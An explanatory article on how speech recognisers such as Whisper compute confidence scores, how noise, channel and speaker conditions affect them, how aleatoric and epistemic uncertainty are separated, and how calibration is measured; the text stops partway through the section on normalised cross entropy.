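# Uncertainty in speech recognition: how noise, channel and speaker condition affect confidence, and why a transcript does not show it

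## How a speech recogniser turns sound into words and a confidence score

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. It is used to caption videos, write notes of medical consultations and produce the text that voice assistants act on. As it transcribes, a recogniser also computes how probable each piece of text is, and developers turn these numbers into a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of the probability that its output is correct. Background noise, a poor telephone line or a speaker who is drunk, tired or ill can make speech harder to recognise and the confidence score less reliable. The transcript alone does not show any of this, because the words look the same whether the recording was clear or not.

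### From waveform to tokens

Much of the research on confidence uses Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. Suppose a nurse says "take fifteen milligrams" into a phone, and the utterance lasts two seconds. The microphone produces a waveform, a series of numbers that trace air pressure over time. Whisper uses 16,000 of these numbers per second, so 32,000 here. A fixed calculation divides the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each window in 80 frequency bands. The result is a spectrogram, in effect an image with time along one side and frequency along the other, about 200 columns wide here. "Fifteen" and "fifty" differ in a small part of that image, mostly in the stress on the second syllable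 and the final "n".

A neural network called the encoder reduces the columns to one vector (a list of numbers) for every 20 milliseconds. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where each vector can take in information from all the others. A second network, the decoder, writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already written. *Transfer Learning from Whisper for Microscopic Intelligibility Prediction* (2024) gives the example of "enjoyed", which can become "enjoy" and "ed". Similarly, "milligrams" might become "mill", "ig" and "rams".

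### Where the probability comes from

At every step the decoder computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. That makes 51,865 scores per step in the version that Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested for *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token) = exp(score of that token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

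If the scores for the word after "take" are 6 for "fifteen", 5 for "fifty" and 2 for "sixteen", with all others negligible, their exponentials are about 403, 148 and 7, which sum to about 559. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The decoder writes "fifteen" with a softmax confidence of 0.72.

Unlike the top probability, entropy depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens. It is the sum of p × log2(1/p) over all tokens, in bits, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. In the example it is about 0.93 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin, because two words share nearly all the probability. If the remaining 0.28 were spread evenly over 28 tokens, the top probability would still be 0.72 but the entropy would rise to 2.2 bits. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022) built confidence scores from entropy in *Fast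 Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*. The simplest score divides the entropy by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from one.

Confidence scores are calibrated if words with a score of 0.72 are right 72% of the time. The training method gives reason to expect poor calibration. *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (2016) explains that the usual training objective reaches its minimum when the network puts all its probability on the one correct symbol. Training therefore rewards very peaked distributions, which leave little room for sensible alternatives such as homophones. A score can be low because the recording does not contain the answer (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks knowledge that more training data would supply (epistemic uncertainty), and the single number from the softmax does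 not show which.

### From tokens to words and utterances

Users want a score for a word or a sentence, so developers have to combine token probabilities. For example, the five tokens of the utterance might have probabilities of 0.98 ("take"), 0.72 ("fifteen"), 0.97 ("mill"), 0.60 ("ig") and 0.99 ("rams"). The probability of "ig" is low because "millilitres" also begins with "mill".

| Rule | Score for "milligrams" | Score for the whole utterance |
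|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The product follows from the chain rule of probability. Each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it, so multiplying them gives the model's probability for the exact sequence. Long sentences therefore score low even when every token is fairly probable. The mean corrects for length, and Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, chose it because it represents the expected share of correct tokens. But the mean can be high even when one important token is doubtful. In "milligrams", two easy tokens can offset a low probability for the one that distinguishes a weight from a volume. *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (2021) justifies using the minimum because one doubtful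 token may be reason enough to doubt the word.

Experiments have not settled how best to combine softmax probabilities into a confidence score for a word. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) scored Whisper's words this way and found that the minimum worked better than the mean or the product. Laptev and Ginsburg preferred the product for the same kind of score on two other types of recogniser. A score of 0.85 from one system and 0.41 from another may therefore reflect equally good evidence.

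Whisper checks each segment as a whole by averaging the logarithms of its token probabilities. Radford and colleagues set the limit at −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. If the average is lower, the software decodes the segment again with more randomness. The nurse's sentence averages −0.18 and passes easily, although both the dose and its unit are in doubt.

A word that the recogniser leaves out has no token and therefore no score, as Jia and Van hamme note. They also point out a mismatch between these scores and beam search, a common procedure that keeps several partial transcripts and picks the one with the best total score. The chosen transcript can include a token that was only the second choice at its step. A second choice can never have a softmax probability above one half, so a correct word chosen this way looks more doubtful than it is.

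### Counting errors and measuring noise

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). An alignment program matches the output to a human reference transcript, counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divides the total by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "take fifteen milligrams" and the recogniser writes "take fifty milligrams now", one substitution and one insertion against three reference words give a WER of 67%. Evaluators usually standardise both texts before comparing them. The public ranking described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) removes punctuation, capitals and filler words, and converts number words to digits.

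On that ranking, the best of 86 systems had an average WER of 5.42% on short English recordings in March 2026. The best figure has since fallen to around 4.4%, according to Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*. They also show that WER does not measure whether an error changes the meaning. For the sentence "I was at home", the outputs "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" all have a WER of 25%, but only "I was home" would be harmless in a police interview. They tested a Whisper variant on spontaneous speech from thirteen young British men with non-standard accents, speaking in a quiet room. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts, and 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning.

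For noise the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the power of the noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log10(speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the speech and the noise have equal power. At 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise. At −18 dB, the noisiest level Huo and colleagues tested, the noise has about 63 times the power of the speech.

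### High probability from little sound

A decoder trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of transcribed speech also learns which words tend to follow others. Radford and colleagues describe Whisper's decoder as a language model conditioned on audio. They also trained it on preceding text so that context could help it interpret ambiguous sound.

Older recognisers scored sound and context separately, so the effect of context is easy to calculate. They multiplied the probability of the sound given the words by the probability of the words themselves, and then normalised. A door slamming over the end of "fifteen" might make the sound fit "fifteen" and "fifty" equally well. If "fifteen milligrams" is nine times as common as "fifty milligrams" in the training text, "fifteen" then gets a probability of 0.9, entirely because of the text. That figure is reliable as long as this nurse's prescriptions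 follow the same frequencies, but it is misleading when the dose is unusual.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) tested such unusual cases in *Beyond Transcription* by synthesising 700 sentences in which a similar-sounding word fitted the context better than the spoken one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases. Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper's encoder to a large language model, did so in 251. The sentences were built to provoke the error, so these counts do not show how often it happens in everyday speech, and the test recorded words rather than confidence scores. The researchers then replaced parts of each network's internal activity with activity recorded from white noise. In Whisper, this brought back the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases when done in the encoder and 126 when done in the decoder. Expectations about meaning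 therefore already shape the encoder's output, and a score taken from the encoder would not be purely acoustic.

Context is also a large part of why modern systems cope with noise. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared nine recognisers, from one without any language model to five built on pretrained large language models. With noise at 0 dB, the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, one of these five, rose from 4.7% to 7.4%, while that of Whisper's large-v3 model rose from 7.8% to 12.1%. They attribute the difference to Qwen's stronger language knowledge, though the two systems also differ in their encoders and training data. Context can also cause errors. In the same study, a speaker with an Indian accent read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

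### What older recognisers offered

Before end-to-end networks, a recogniser typically produced a word lattice, a compact network of competing words in which each path through it is one possible transcript. A word's confidence was the total probability of all paths containing it. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, illustrate this with ten candidate transcripts for the spoken words "I'm doing fine". The most probable candidate, "I do inside", had a probability of 0.16 and got every word wrong. But seven of the ten contained "doing", and their probabilities added to 0.49, against 0.29 for "do". Choosing the most probable word at each position gave "by doing fine", with one error. They also compressed such lattices into confusion networks, which list the rival words for each position with their probabilities.

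Lattices stay compact because different paths can share the same continuation. In an encoder-decoder model such as Whisper, each step depends on all the preceding output, so the continuations of "take fifteen" and "take fifty" must be computed separately, and the number of branches grows very quickly. *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the exact calculation as computationally prohibitive. This leaves the softmax probability along one chosen path as the measure of confidence.

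One experiment compared an older-style recogniser with an encoder-decoder model, both trained on the same 100 hours of speech. Both reached a word error rate (WER) of 7 to 8%. The researchers then kept only utterances above a confidence threshold and raised it step by step. The older system's WER fell steadily, but the encoder-decoder's rose sharply at the highest thresholds because some of its most confident transcripts were badly wrong.

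### Systems that pass on text and systems that receive sound

Many applications use a cascade, in which a recogniser writes the transcript and a text-only language model summarises it or answers a question from it. *AuRA* (2026) calls the transcript a bottleneck interface between speech and language. The transcript normally omits rival words and their probabilities, so the language model receives "fifteen" without the 0.27 probability for "fifty". An audio language model instead receives the sound, usually as the output of an audio encoder.

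A product's components do not show which arrangement it uses. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) describes a popular recogniser design in which a small connecting network, the projector, feeds an encoder's output into a large language model. Six of the ten most accurate systems on the March 2026 leaderboard used a language model as the decoder. If such a system only transcribes and another model reads the transcript, the product is still a cascade. Conversely, a model with access to the sound does not necessarily use it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one audio language model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like a cascade built on the same language model.

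### Who relies on the score

People who correct transcripts use word scores to decide where to look, and software can highlight every word that scores below a threshold. Voice agents use the scores to decide whether to act or ask the speaker to repeat. With a threshold of 0.8, an agent that uses the mean word score would accept the nurse's instruction at 0.85, while one that uses the lowest word score would ask the nurse to repeat it.

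Transcription errors matter most in medical and legal work. Harrington and colleagues list healthcare, probation and law enforcement among the sectors now adopting ASR, usually relying on a person to check the transcript. In their data, about a quarter of the substitutions made sense and sounded like what was said, but changed the meaning, which makes them hard to catch by reading. In a pilot study with good audio, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. The recordings also contained 69 passages that the researchers could not make out despite their phonetic training. The recogniser supplied words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

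## Uncertainty in the recording and uncertainty in the model

When a nurse dictates a dose, a speech recogniser may give "fifteen" a softmax probability of 0.5 for different reasons. A door may have slammed over the end of the word, so that the recording fits "fifteen" and "fifty" equally well. The remedy is then to ask the nurse to repeat the dose. Or the recording may be clear, but the nurse has an accent that was rare in the training data. In that case a repetition would probably leave the same doubt, and the remedy is to train the recogniser on more speakers with that accent.

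Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the recording and remains however well developers train the model. If we collected every utterance that would produce exactly this recording, and the speakers had said "fifteen" in half of them and "fifty" in the other half, even a perfect model would give each word a probability of 0.5. The aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of these true proportions, here 1 bit. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A finite training set is compatible with many different models, which may give different probabilities for the same recording, and better data would rule some of them out. Speech researchers often call the two kinds data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty, respectively.

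### Splitting the total with several models

Nobody can observe the true proportions, so researchers estimate both kinds by comparing several models trained for the same task, known as an ensemble. Each member gives its own probabilities for the word, and the average of these is the ensemble's prediction. The entropy of that average is the total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two parts:

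entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The average entropy measures how uncertain the members' individual predictions are, and it serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Formally, the disagreement is the mutual information between the word and the choice of model, or the average number of bits by which knowing the right member would reduce uncertainty about the word. It is never negative, because the entropy of the averaged distribution is always at least as high as the average entropy of the members' distributions.

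Suppose the nurse said "fifteen" and two models each give probabilities for "fifteen" and "fifty", in that order:

| Case | Model A | Model B | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Opposite answers | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

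A model that gives two words probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.95 × log2(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log2(1/0.05), or about 0.29 bits. If two such models favour opposite words, their average is 0.5 for each word, which has an entropy of 1 bit. About 0.71 bits of that comes from the disagreement between the models. Two models that each give both words 0.5 have the same average, so the two cases can be told apart only from each model's separate output.

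When both models favour the same wrong word, the ensemble looks confident, and no calculation on its outputs can reveal the error. This can happen if both learned from the same data, in which "fifty milligrams" was far more common. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that the spread among models does not include any bias the models share. One of their examples is a model that is too simple for its data and makes inaccurate predictions with low uncertainty.

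Shared bias can also put uncertainty in the wrong category. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows that it makes estimates of aleatoric uncertainty too high and of epistemic uncertainty too low. For example, if the two undecided models both give 0.5 because neither had training data with the nurse's accent, the formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, although better training data would remove it.

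### Ensembles and dropout sampling

The usual way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times from different random starting values. This multiplies the computation needed for training, so many researchers use dropout sampling instead. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at every training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in dropout sampling they leave it on and run the same recording through the network several times. Each pass uses a slightly different network, so researchers can use the variation between passes in place of the disagreement between members of an ensemble. *Analyzing Uncertainties in Speech Recognition Using Dropout* (Vyas, Dighe and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to speech. The method requires a network trained with dropout, which excludes Whisper.

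Disagreement also depends on how the members were trained. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for two idealised kinds of training. If training leads every member to the same predictions, disagreement falls to zero even where epistemic uncertainty remains. If many different networks fit the training data perfectly, their disagreement on new input reflects their random starting values, and its size depends on a setting the developer chose.

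### Six recognisers on unfamiliar speech

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, were the first to study this decomposition in autoregressive speech recognisers, which, like Whisper, choose each token based on the tokens before it. The entropy of a whole transcript is a sum over every possible sequence of tokens, and there are far too many to compute. Malinin and Gales therefore calculated uncertainty only along the transcripts that beam search found, giving more weight to the more probable ones and correcting for length.

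Researchers trained six copies of one network on LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading books aloud. The copies differed only in their random starting values. Combining the six reduced the word error rate on clean test recordings from 5.6% to 4.2%. The researchers then tested whether uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar speech than on the clean recordings. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar recording gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A measure that couldn't distinguish the two would score 50%.

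The area was about 77% for noisier and harder read speech, 98% for recordings of meetings and 99.9% for French. Total uncertainty and disagreement alone gave nearly the same results, with their best versions differing by at most half a percentage point. This is surprising for French, where disagreement should have had an advantage because training on French would remove most of the uncertainty, which makes it largely epistemic by definition.

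Malinin and Gales suggest that recognisers usually produce very peaked probabilities, which become flatter when conditions do not match the training data, so the entropy of each model in an ensemble rises along with the disagreement between the models. They also point out that a recogniser's input carries information about the language, the speaker, the background noise and the recording conditions, which makes unfamiliar input easier to detect.

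The researchers' translation models, which receive only text, gave different results. Models trained to translate English into German often copied French sentences to the output with high confidence, so total uncertainty was lower on French than on English. Its area was 27% at best, while the best measure of disagreement between models reached about 81%. Measuring disagreement therefore helps most when the individual models are confident on unfamiliar input.

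Later work on images found the same overlap that Malinin and Gales saw in speech. The ICLR Blogposts review *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* reports that estimates meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty work about as well for detecting unfamiliar images as those meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. The review gives a similar reason, which is that the predicted probabilities become flatter on unfamiliar input.

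Total uncertainty was better than disagreement at finding wrong words. On the meeting recordings, total uncertainty scored 74.6% and the best measure of disagreement scored 71.8%. Random guessing would score 41%, the share of tokens that were wrong. On clean read speech the figures were 36.3% and 32.7%, against 3.8% for guessing. This makes sense, since a word can be wrong because of the recording or the model. The experiment does not show which acoustic causes raised the uncertainty, because meetings differ from audiobooks in their microphones, vocabulary, speaking style and noise all at once.

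### Changing one cause at a time

*Quantifying prediction uncertainties in automatic speaker verification systems* (Jing, Sethu and colleagues, 2025) varied the causes of uncertainty separately in speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. It starts from the observation that a noisy recording of the right person and a clear recording of someone else can get the same low similarity score, though a bank would want to treat them differently. The researchers kept the network that summarises each voice fixed and drew 100 versions of the component that compares the summaries, all plausible given the training data. They then used the formula above to split the uncertainty for 37,720 pairs of recordings.

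Disagreement rose with less training data, as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should. Reducing the number of training speakers from 806 to 406 raised it by 42%, and halving the number of recordings per speaker from 80 to 40 raised it by 22%. With fewer speakers, the error rate rose only from 6.8% to 7.0%. When the researchers added noise to the test recordings, at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 dB down to −20 dB, average entropy rose with the noise, as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should. Disagreement also rose when they cut the test recordings to as little as a tenth of their length.

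The effect of length is harder to reconcile with the definitions. A short clip contains less information about a voice, so even a perfect model would be less certain, and more training data could not supply the missing information. Much of this uncertainty is therefore aleatoric by definition, yet it appeared as disagreement, possibly because the system was trained on three-second segments, so clips shorter than a second were also unfamiliar.

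The clean separation also depended on resetting the system's decision threshold for each condition using labelled test recordings, which a system in use would not have. With a fixed threshold, the estimates no longer properly reflected extreme noise and very short clips. When Jing and colleagues compared recordings of naturally different lengths instead of shortening recordings by cutting, all the entropy-based measures changed with length.

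### Most causes contribute to both kinds

Most of the things that make speech hard to recognise raise both kinds of uncertainty:

| Cause | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Noise covers the sounds that distinguish two words | The training data contained little noise of this type |
| Telephone line | The line removes high frequencies or loses pieces of the signal | The training data came mostly from better microphones |
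| Whispering | The vocal folds do not vibrate, so cues from the voice are missing | The training data consisted mainly of normal speech |
| Unfamiliar accent | Two words may sound alike in that accent | Few training speakers had the accent |
| Slurred speech | Distinct sounds merge | Few training speakers slurred their words |
| Names | "Smith" and "Smyth" sound the same | The name never occurred in training |

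Whispered speech can create uncertainty in both the recording and the model. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech rather than the Whisper recogniser, cites experiments in which missing information from the vocal folds degraded recognition more than any other factor. It also attributes high error rates to training on normal speech. More whispered training data would help with the unfamiliar patterns, but it could not restore sounds the speaker did not make.

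The table takes for granted that it is clear what "irreducible" means. Noise, accents and disputed words each put pressure on that assumption.

### Noise that a repetition would remove

Suppose a noisy recording favours "fifteen" over "fifty" by 3 to 1, and the two doses are equally common. A perfect model would give "fifteen" a probability of 0.75, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. By definition, all of this uncertainty is aleatoric. The voice agent then asks the nurse to repeat the dose, and the new recording, with fresh noise, also favours "fifteen" by 3 to 1. The odds multiply to 9 to 1, so the probability rises to 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. A second microphone in another part of the room could have the same effect if the noise reached it differently. Running a perfect model again on the original recording would not change the probability or the entropy.

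The uncertainty was therefore irreducible from one recording, though an agent that could ask for another could reduce it. The ICLR Blogposts review discusses the same puzzle for chatbots that can ask follow-up questions. It draws on the engineering researchers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who argue that uncertainty can count as epistemic while someone may still gather more information, and becomes aleatoric when they decide to stop. In their view, modellers choose the label and use it to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

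Aleatoric uncertainty can be defined objectively if the definition always states what the system observed. It is then the entropy of the word given this recording, and adding a second recording gives a different quantity. But a developer who calls a doubt "irreducible" without saying what the system could observe may discourage users from trying the simplest remedy, which is to ask the speaker again.

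### An accent missing from the training data

Uncertainty about an unfamiliar accent is epistemic, which is usually defined as the kind of uncertainty that more training data removes. Young proves that this depends on which data is added. In the simplest example, a hidden coin flip determines the answer to every question of type 1, while the answers to questions of type 0 are unrelated to it. If all the training data is of type 0, a model has one bit of uncertainty about a question of type 1. A single example of type 1 would remove that uncertainty, but a million more examples of type 0 would not reduce it.

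The same could happen to a recogniser if developers kept adding American speech to improve its performance on Nigerian English. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The boundary between them is gradual, because the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to the share that are useful. If one recording in 10,000 were useful, developers would need on the order of 10,000 recordings before the uncertainty fell much.

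If disagreement indicates missing knowledge, it should help developers choose what data to collect. Dossou (2023), in *Advancing African-Accented English Speech Recognition*, tested this on 200 hours of English speech with more than 120 African accents. Dossou trained recognisers on 30% of the training clips and ran each remaining clip through them ten times with dropout on. A clip's uncertainty score was the spread in WER across its ten transcripts, each measured against the correct one. Dossou then added the most uncertain clips to the training data, in three rounds.

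Averaged over four recognisers, WER on general sentences fell from 21.4% to 15.6%, a relative reduction of 27%, with about 45% less training data than the baselines used. New clips would have no correct transcript yet in practice, and a variant that compared the ten transcripts only with one another reached 16.3%. The most informative comparison is with randomly chosen clips, which Dossou reports for one recogniser. Its WER on clinical sentences was 24.6% with the uncertain clips and 35.7% with random ones. The gap was much smaller on general sentences, at 10.1% against 11.1%. However, one recogniser's WER on general sentences rose from 17.4% to 19.0% with the method.

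Choosing clips with high disagreement gave better results than choosing at random, which suggests that, for this recogniser at least, much of the disagreement was on speech it could learn from. If the disagreement had come from clips too noisy to teach the model anything, choosing them should have done worse than choosing at random.

### Words on which transcribers disagree

If careful listeners write different words for the same recording, the recording may not contain enough information to determine what was said. For *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) collected 46 hours of transcribed Chicago police radio traffic. Transcribers put square brackets around words they were 50 to 90% sure of and marked passages as unintelligible if they were less than 50% sure. About 13% of transmissions contained a passage marked unintelligible.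 When the researchers compared transcripts of the same audio, using one as the reference for another, the median WER was 25.9% for professional transcribers and 28.9% for the others. Transcribers disagreed most often on the "unintelligible" mark, so they differed even on whether the words could be made out.

The recognisers also made errors that training could fix. One had a WER of 53.8% before training on any police recordings and 27.0% after training on 33 hours of them. About half of its errors therefore came from a lack of relevant training, although some of the gain may reflect the transcribers' conventions. The improvement carried over to two police zones left out of the training data, where WER was 30 to 31%.

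The remaining 27% is close to the human figure, but it may not all be aleatoric, because the transcribers and the recogniser had different information. The transcribers worked with long stretches of audio, while the recogniser received one transmission at a time. An earlier exchange may make an unclear street name obvious, so some of the recogniser's remaining errors might disappear if it received the whole conversation. The transcribers also had gaps in their knowledge. The researchers gave the professionals a list of street names and common police jargon, and misspelled street names account for some of the disagreement.

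How much transcribers disagree also depends on the material and their transcription style. For US religious radio broadcasts, where much of the speech is clear and planned, *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a WER of 2.57% between two human transcripts. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compared four human versions of the same African American English recordings and found WERs between 10% and 20%. Some transcribers write down every repetition and "um", and others leave them out, so their transcripts can differ even when they hear the same words.

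To separate style from error, *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (2024) accepts a recogniser's wording if it matches any of several human transcripts. The paper acknowledges that this also accepts the transcribers' mistakes. Human disagreement is therefore useful evidence of aleatoric uncertainty, but not a direct measurement of it.

### Can the two kinds be separated in practice?

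Which uncertainty counts as "irreducible" always depends on what someone observes, such as one recording or two, or a single transmission or the whole conversation. It can also depend on the type of model. If a model is too simple to represent the differences between two accents, no amount of data will correct it. Some researchers therefore count the resulting error as aleatoric, while others count it as epistemic because a better model would remove it. The ICLR Blogposts review documents this conflict and another about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. If a learner has ruled out all but two explanations, and these give opposite answers with certainty, its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum when measured by disagreement but close to the minimum when measured by how many explanations remain.

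Even with agreed definitions, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may carry nearly the same information. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), tested twelve methods, including ensembles and dropout sampling, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the two estimates ranked the images in much the same order, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical order.

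Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues put this part at 0.45 or less. They also found that estimators built for different purposes can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The correlation between a method trained to detect unfamiliar images and the ordinary uncertainty of a single classifier was only 0.15.

In August 2026 Wizgall and colleagues, with Mucsányi as a co-author, published a partial reply. They took 13 real datasets of numerical tables and used known formulas with known noise to generate the values to be predicted, so they could calculate the true uncertainties. When they defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of plausible answers, the true values of the two kinds of uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.36 between an ensemble of neural networks' estimates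 of the two, and 0.50 between the estimates from dropout sampling. On this evidence, the methods mix the two kinds much less than the earlier work suggested.

The reply does not overturn the ImageNet result, because the earlier study allowed for unavoidable correlation and still found a large excess. The new tests involved predicting numbers from tables, a very different task from choosing words from sound. The excess was also larger when the researchers counted a model's bias as part of its epistemic uncertainty. A low correlation between two estimates does not make either of them accurate. Across 17 methods, the estimates' correlation with the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

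Another response is to train the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses a separate part of the network for each, with prediction error as the training target for epistemic uncertainty and persistent label ambiguity as the target for aleatoric uncertainty. This greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks without harming accuracy, and the aleatoric estimates followed the ambiguity shown by human annotators. For speech, this training would require several human transcripts of each recording, which are expensive to collect.

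The ICLR Blogposts review recommends starting from the sources of uncertainty and the task at hand, whatever each source is called. A voice agent that hears the nurse's prescription needs to know whether asking again is likely to help, while a developer needs to know which speakers to record next. An uncertainty score that rises with noise but stays low for an unfamiliar accent could work well for the agent but be of little use to the developer.

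## What it means for a confidence score to be calibrated, and how this is measured

Calibration, the agreement between confidence scores and the actual share of right words, can be written as a formula:

P(right | score = s) = s, for every score s

Accuracy is the share of words that are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right words above wrong ones, regardless of their values. If a recogniser gets 60% of its words right and gives every word a score of 0.6, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but the accuracy is poor and the scores do not help anyone find the errors.

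Suppose a recogniser writes 1,000 words, half from clean recordings and half from noisy ones. It gets 475 of the clean words right (95%) and 325 of the noisy words (65%), which makes 800 in total. Three scorers then assign confidence to these words:

| Scorer | Score for clean words | Score for noisy words |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Matched | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Inflated | 0.99 | 0.85 |

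### Calibration within a condition

The constant scorer is calibrated over the 1,000 words as a whole, because 80% of them are right. But its score is 0.15 too low for the clean words and 0.15 too high for the noisy ones. A user on a noisy line would expect one wrong word in five and get more than one in three. To rule this out, calibration has to hold within each condition:

P(right | score = s, condition = c) = s, for every score s and condition c

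Scores that meet this requirement stay calibrated when the proportions of the conditions change. If 800 of the next 1,000 words are noisy, overall accuracy falls to 71%. The constant scorer is then overconfident by 0.09 even on average, while the matched scorer is still calibrated.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, explain why ordinary calibration is a weak requirement. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right when it gives that score, whether or not the score depends on the input. A system that ignores the recording and always gives its average accuracy as its confidence score is therefore perfectly calibrated.

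### Expected calibration error

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the words into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average score:

ECE = sum over bins of (words in bin / all words) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

The inflated scorer's ECE is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.12. The ECE is zero for both the constant and the matched scorer, although only the matched scorer's numbers contain any information about the words. The constant scorer's ECE is 0.15 in each condition when the two are computed separately.

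ECE uses absolute values, so it does not show whether scores are too high or too low. Huo and colleagues therefore also reported the accuracy of each score range at every noise level. A simpler method is to report the average score minus the accuracy for each condition. For the constant scorer, this difference is −0.15 on clean words and +0.15 on noisy ones.

ECE also depends on the bins. A scorer might give clean words 0.79 and noisy words 0.81, which is the wrong way round. With ten equal bins, the two groups fall on either side of 0.80, and ECE is 0.16. With four equal bins, both groups fall between 0.75 and 1, their errors cancel, and ECE is zero. *V-ECE*, a 2026 paper, describes one alternative to fixed bins, which smooths over neighbouring scores, and proposes another, which gives a one-sided bound on the calibration error.

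Even with good bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) can hide a serious problem in a small group of words, because it is an average dominated by the high and fairly reliable scores that an accurate recogniser gives most words. Jia and Van hamme therefore emphasise the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin, and let the data determine the number and width of the bins. For the softmax scores of words in clean read speech, they found an ECE of 1.67% but a maximum error of 17.91%.

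### Log loss, normalised cross entropy and the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score give every word its own penalty and then take the average. If a word's score is c, the penalties are:

| Measure | If the word is right | If the word is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | log2(1/c) | log2(1/(1 − c)) |
| Brier score | (1 − c)² | c² |

Both are proper scoring rules, so the expected penalty is lowest when the score equals the true probability. A noisy word in the example is right 65% of the time. Scoring it 0.65 gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.2275, and scoring it 0.80 gives 0.25.

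Speech researchers usually convert log loss into normalised cross entropy (NCE), which compares it with the log loss of a baseline that gives every word the overall accuracy:

NCE = (baseline log loss − log loss of the scores) / baseline log loss

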